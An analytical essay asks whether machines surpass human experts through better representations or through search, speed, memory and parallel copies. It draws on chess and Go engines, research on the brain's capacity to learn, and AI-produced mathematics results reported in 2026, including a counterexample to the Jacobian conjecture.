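Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016; published in a journal in 2017) approaches the question through research on human experts, including Gary Klein's account of how firefighters make decisions. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and immediately knows what to do. In a less familiar situation, such as rescuing somebody from an awkward spot, the firefighter imagines attaching a harness in different places and considers whether it would injure the person. Sotala therefore divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation, and asks how an AI could improve on each.

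Sotala assumes that an AI's abilities will depend on its representations, because he knows of no serious alternative account of expertise. Holding's theory of chess, which emphasised search and judgement, was a serious alternative. Sotala also uses Ericsson's definition of a mental representation, which includes anything that corresponds to what the brain is thinking about. Under that definition, expertise could hardly depend on anything else. The claim is more interesting if it refers to native representations, but the chess evidence only partly supports that version. Masters find much better moves than amateurs while looking only slightly further ahead, but they also make more blunders when they have less time to look ahead.

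Human limits are easiest to see in mental simulation. According to Klein, people can usually imagine only about three interacting causes and six steps. He describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would change after socialism. The professor expected unemployment to rise from less than 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants, a factor he could have added to his model. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, and didn't simulate anything.

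An AI could consider thousands of factors, as ordinary computer models already do, and investigate several at once. To predict whether Saudi Arabia will cut oil production, one process might analyze the kingdom's finances while another analyzed world demand, and a third could combine their results. These advantages would come from memory and parallel work rather than from representation.

However, the best human forecasters don't seem to succeed by considering many more factors than others. Sotala discusses a forecasting tournament in which a perfect score was 0 and always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.5. After a year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, roughly what you would get by always giving 65 per cent to the outcome that occurred. The rest scored 0.37, which corresponds to about 57 per cent. The best forecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100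 days ahead. Some of the best spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. They must have been better at choosing or weighing the factors they used, which is closer to having a good representation than to having a large memory.

Sotala argues that what is predictable depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. More recently, software has found that men who "like" a Facebook page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" are more likely to be heterosexual. No human expert would have predicted that, but anyone can understand it, so people can represent this pattern even though they had overlooked it.

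Sotala also expects machines to learn faster. AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total, whereas Lee Sedol had played professionally since 1995. AlphaGo was faster because it studied far more games in parallel, though it learned less from each one than Lee did. Sotala thinks a future AI with better attention and a larger working memory could also learn from fewer examples. He acknowledges that many of the advantages he describes seem to depend on computing power. His analysis gives good reasons to expect machines to surpass experts, but not to think that representation would be the main cause.

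### Can the cortex learn anything?

The argument also assumes that human brains can't build certain representations. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the website LessWrong, takes almost the opposite view. It proposes that genes provide a rough layout, a few simple circuits and a way of learning, and that people acquire nearly everything else through experience. If so, human experts are limited by a lack of time and data rather than by the brain's hardware.

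The essay's best evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, which then developed detectors for edges at different angles, much like those in ordinary visual cortex. The ferrets could see with it. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned people with this skill and found that the echoes activated brain areas that normally process vision.

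On this view, people fail at many tasks because they haven't yet had the time or motivation to learn them. The essay compares the brain to an Intel 486, a 1989 computer processor. A 486 would take longer than a lifetime to finish some calculations, but that doesn't make it the wrong kind of machine to do them.

The rewired ferrets didn't see as well as normal ones. The essay suggests that crude surgery may be to blame, but the hearing areas may also have been less suited to vision. Echolocation, like sight, involves working out where things are. These cases show that the cortex can use information from different senses, but not that it is equally flexible about the kind of structure it has to find, which was the problem with reading speech from spectrograms.

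A system that can learn something in principle may still need a very large number of examples to do so. A simple neural network that treats every pixel of a picture separately could eventually learn to recognise cats anywhere in the picture, but it would need far more examples than a network designed on the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. Both networks learn by adjusting their connections to reduce errors, but they start with different structures. The brain's starting structure could likewise make some patterns easy to learn and others impractically slow, even if it ruled out none of them.

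The essay concedes that differences of quantity can become "effectively qualitative". Ruoss's chess network, for instance, learned from ten million games. A person who played through a game every ten minutes, sixteen hours a day, would need about 285 years to see them all. But grandmasters reach a similar strength after seeing a tiny fraction of that number, so people learn much more from each example.

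If a person could learn a representation only after 285 years of practice, we could describe this as a limit on what people can learn or on how fast they learn. The difference matters for predicting what machines could do. If people only need more time, a simulated human brain running a thousand times faster would have the same advantage as any other machine, but if no amount of practice would be enough, learning the representation would require a mind with a different design.

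### What overtook the grandmasters

Chess has the longest record of machines catching up with human experts. In 2013, Kellman and Massey argued that perceptual learning still let grandmasters compete with computers, and estimated that it was equivalent to searching about two billion moves per second. By their own figures, a computer takes a ten-second turn to examine two billion moves, so they should have said 200 million per second, which would still make it a remarkable ability.

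But grandmasters had lost their chance of beating the best programs before 2013. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, though it examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Programmers had found better ways to choose which lines to search and to evaluate the resulting positions.

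In 2018 David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish's developers then gave their program a small neural network for judging positions, which made it much stronger. So engines overtook people partly by getting better at judging a position without working everything out, an ability Kellman and Massey admired in grandmasters.

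This is good evidence that representations matter, but not that they matter more than search. In a ten-second turn, AlphaZero would still examine tens of thousands of times as many positions as a grandmaster. Ruoss's network is a fairer comparison because it scores only the legal moves. There are about 38 of these in a typical middle game, which isn't very different from the sixteen or so that a person examines. The network played roughly as well as a grandmaster.

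DeepMind measured the contribution of search in Go more directly. In 2017 it tested a program called AlphaGo Zero with and without search, and rated the results on the Elo scale:

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, enough that the version without search would almost never beat the full one. Without search, AlphaGo Zero wouldn't have matched the program that beat Lee. Ratings from games between programs can exaggerate such gaps, and better networks have appeared since. Even so, DeepMind's test without search is strong evidence against crediting AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play mainly to its representation.

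Search doesn't deserve all the credit either. The network selects which moves to search, and a search guided by a poor network would waste most of its time. The network also learned from the results of earlier searches, so its representation partly consists of conclusions that the program once had to work out. Human players do something similar when they calculate a combination once and recognise it the next time. In both cases, representation and search may depend on each other too much for either to be assigned a percentage of the skill.

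### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can still ask what would happen to a machine's lead if they removed one advantage at a time. In chess, they could run four tests:

| Test | What researchers would do | What it would suggest if the machine lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thinking time | Give people much longer per move, to offset the machine's speed | It was winning by speed |
| Equal search | Let the machine examine only as many positions as a person does | It was winning by search |
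| Equal examples | Train the machine only on as many games as a grandmaster has studied | It was winning by amount of experience |
| Teaching | Train people on the machine's solutions, then test them on new positions | People had overlooked patterns that they could learn |

To test the effect of copying, researchers would compare a person with one copy of the machine rather than a thousand working together. If the machine kept its lead in every test, the best remaining explanation would be that it has a representation people can't acquire.

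None of these tests is perfect. A person with a week to choose a move may still lose track of the variations, so researchers would have to provide a spare board and a notebook to avoid testing working memory as well as speed. Limiting a program's search is also difficult, because some networks do part of their looking ahead internally, as Leela's seems to.

A fair test with equal examples would be hard to design, because a chess network starts with no experience, whereas a child who learns chess has already spent years learning about objects and space. Still, if researchers trained Ruoss's network only on the games one grandmaster has studied, it would almost certainly play badly. That would suggest that the machine's lead depends on having more experience than people have time to get, rather than on a better way of learning.

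The short lessons with retinal photographs and AlphaZero's puzzles showed only that people could learn something. The most informative test would be to train people for hundreds of hours with good feedback and plot their progress. If their scores were still rising at the end, too little training would be the obvious explanation for the remaining gap between them and a network trained on the same examples. If their scores levelled off far below the network's, that would be much better evidence of a limit on what people can acquire.

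### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics now offers a more striking case of machines outperforming experts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians or AIs had solved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. They had solved fewer than 32 in total from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all.

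These figures show that AI can do mathematics that people hadn't managed to do, but not how it does it. Yudkowsky's two adding machines gave the same answers by quite different methods, and a proof is equally valid whether it came from insight, a huge memory or thousands of failed attempts.

#### A counterexample that brute force would have missed

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map moves every point (x, y, z) to a new point, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that start close together can't end up in the same place. The conjecture was that points far apart couldn't either, so the map could always be reversed.

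In July 2026, Alpöge announced a map that breaks the rule:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

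In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) explains why brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has 360. The map's Jacobian determinant can have degree up to 18, and it is constant only if the coefficients of its 1,329 non-constant terms are all zero. (Tao's note gives 1,299, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.) With so many more conditions than coefficients to adjust, we wouldn't normally expect an interesting solution to exist, let alone to find one by trying maps at random.

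Mathematicians later found a way of looking at the formula that makes it seem less miraculous. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different linear-quadratic pairs, because any of its three factors could be the linear one. But if the linear expression isn't also a factor of the quadratic, it stays clear which factor was which when the cubic changes very slightly. Pairs that are close together therefore give different cubics, even though pairs that are far apart can give the same one.

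A counterexample has to behave this way. The remaining step is to show that some of these pairs correspond exactly to the points of ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Somebody who thought of the problem as one about factors would have far fewer maps to consider than somebody adjusting 360 coefficients. A good representation narrows a search in this way, but Tao's argument rules out only blind search, so it doesn't show that Fable had one. Fable might have tried many structured families of maps before one worked, or remembered a useful construction from a paper. In the forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit wrote that nobody had published the model's reasoning, and tried to reconstruct it by having one copy of Fable write hints for another, but reasoning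 reconstructed from the answer may be nothing like the original.

#### Speed, copies and search

The figures don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast machine could do by testing many candidates. Counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also reports a share of about a fifth among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

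OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of computing on average and between 1 and 20 million tokens, or short pieces of text. That is very roughly 750,000 to 15 million words, which a person reading 250 words a minute could finish in 50 to 1,000 hours. Many mathematicians have spent longer than that on a single problem, so the model can't have succeeded just by doing years of human thinking in an afternoon.

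But that calculation isn't quite fair to people. It treats each word as an equal amount of thought, even though the model does a vast amount of parallel computation to produce one. Some of the 4,000 problems may also have received very little human attention. OpenAI's most famous result from October, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

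Teams of cooperating copies don't explain most of the October results either. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. But OpenAI could run that agent on 4,000 problems, more than any mathematician could attempt, and find the ones it could solve. Copying therefore explains much of the total number of results, even if it doesn't explain the individual proofs.

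The choice of problems also affects the total. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest successes as answers to questions by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, and asked what made those questions unusual. By October, the results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Even a wide range of successes can mislead, though, if people and machines find different problems easy. In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, recorded before these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that mathematicians prove different theorems partly because they approach problems differently. We would expect a new kind of mind to solve some problems that everyone else had failed to solve, even if its representations were no better overall.

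How much the model searched is harder to judge, because OpenAI released its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the results. For example, the model produced a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions. Mathematicians settled the question for whole-number solutions in 1970, but got stuck on fractions because nobody could find a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't use one. The finished proof would look the same whether the model found early on that it didn't need the formula, which would suggest a better way of representing the problem, or found this route after hundreds of failures, which would suggest that search contributed more.

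#### Memory and teaching

Memory is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats a saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them. One of his is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. He found that OpenAI's model had used this trick in its solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

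A model trained on a large part of the mathematical literature can draw on far more tricks than any person knows. But it also has to identify which one fits, and Sauer's trick isn't an obvious choice for both problems. Recognising that it applies is like a chess master recognising that a bishop sacrifice is worth considering. In both cases, memory supplies the patterns and a good representation makes it possible to find the right one. To separate the effects of memory and representation, researchers could train a model on only the papers that one mathematician has read. It would probably do badly, because people learn so much more from each example. That result would suggest that the advantage of today's models depends heavily on how much material they were trained on.

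There is already some evidence that people can learn the new ideas. Within days of the Jacobian announcement, Tao could explain the counterexample with relatively little advanced geometry. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that once mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they could use them to do new things. If he is right, human mathematicians had overlooked these ideas but can understand them.

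Understanding a proof is much easier than finding one, however. A class A chess player can follow a grandmaster's combination and still fail to spot the next one. A fair test would give one group of mathematicians several AI proofs that share an idea, and another group equally good proofs that don't. Both groups would then work on problems that no person had solved but that a model had solved with the same idea, with its solutions withheld. If the first group solved more of them, they would have learned to recognise where the idea applies. If they understood every proof but did no better even after years of such study, that would begin to suggest that the model had a representation people can't build.
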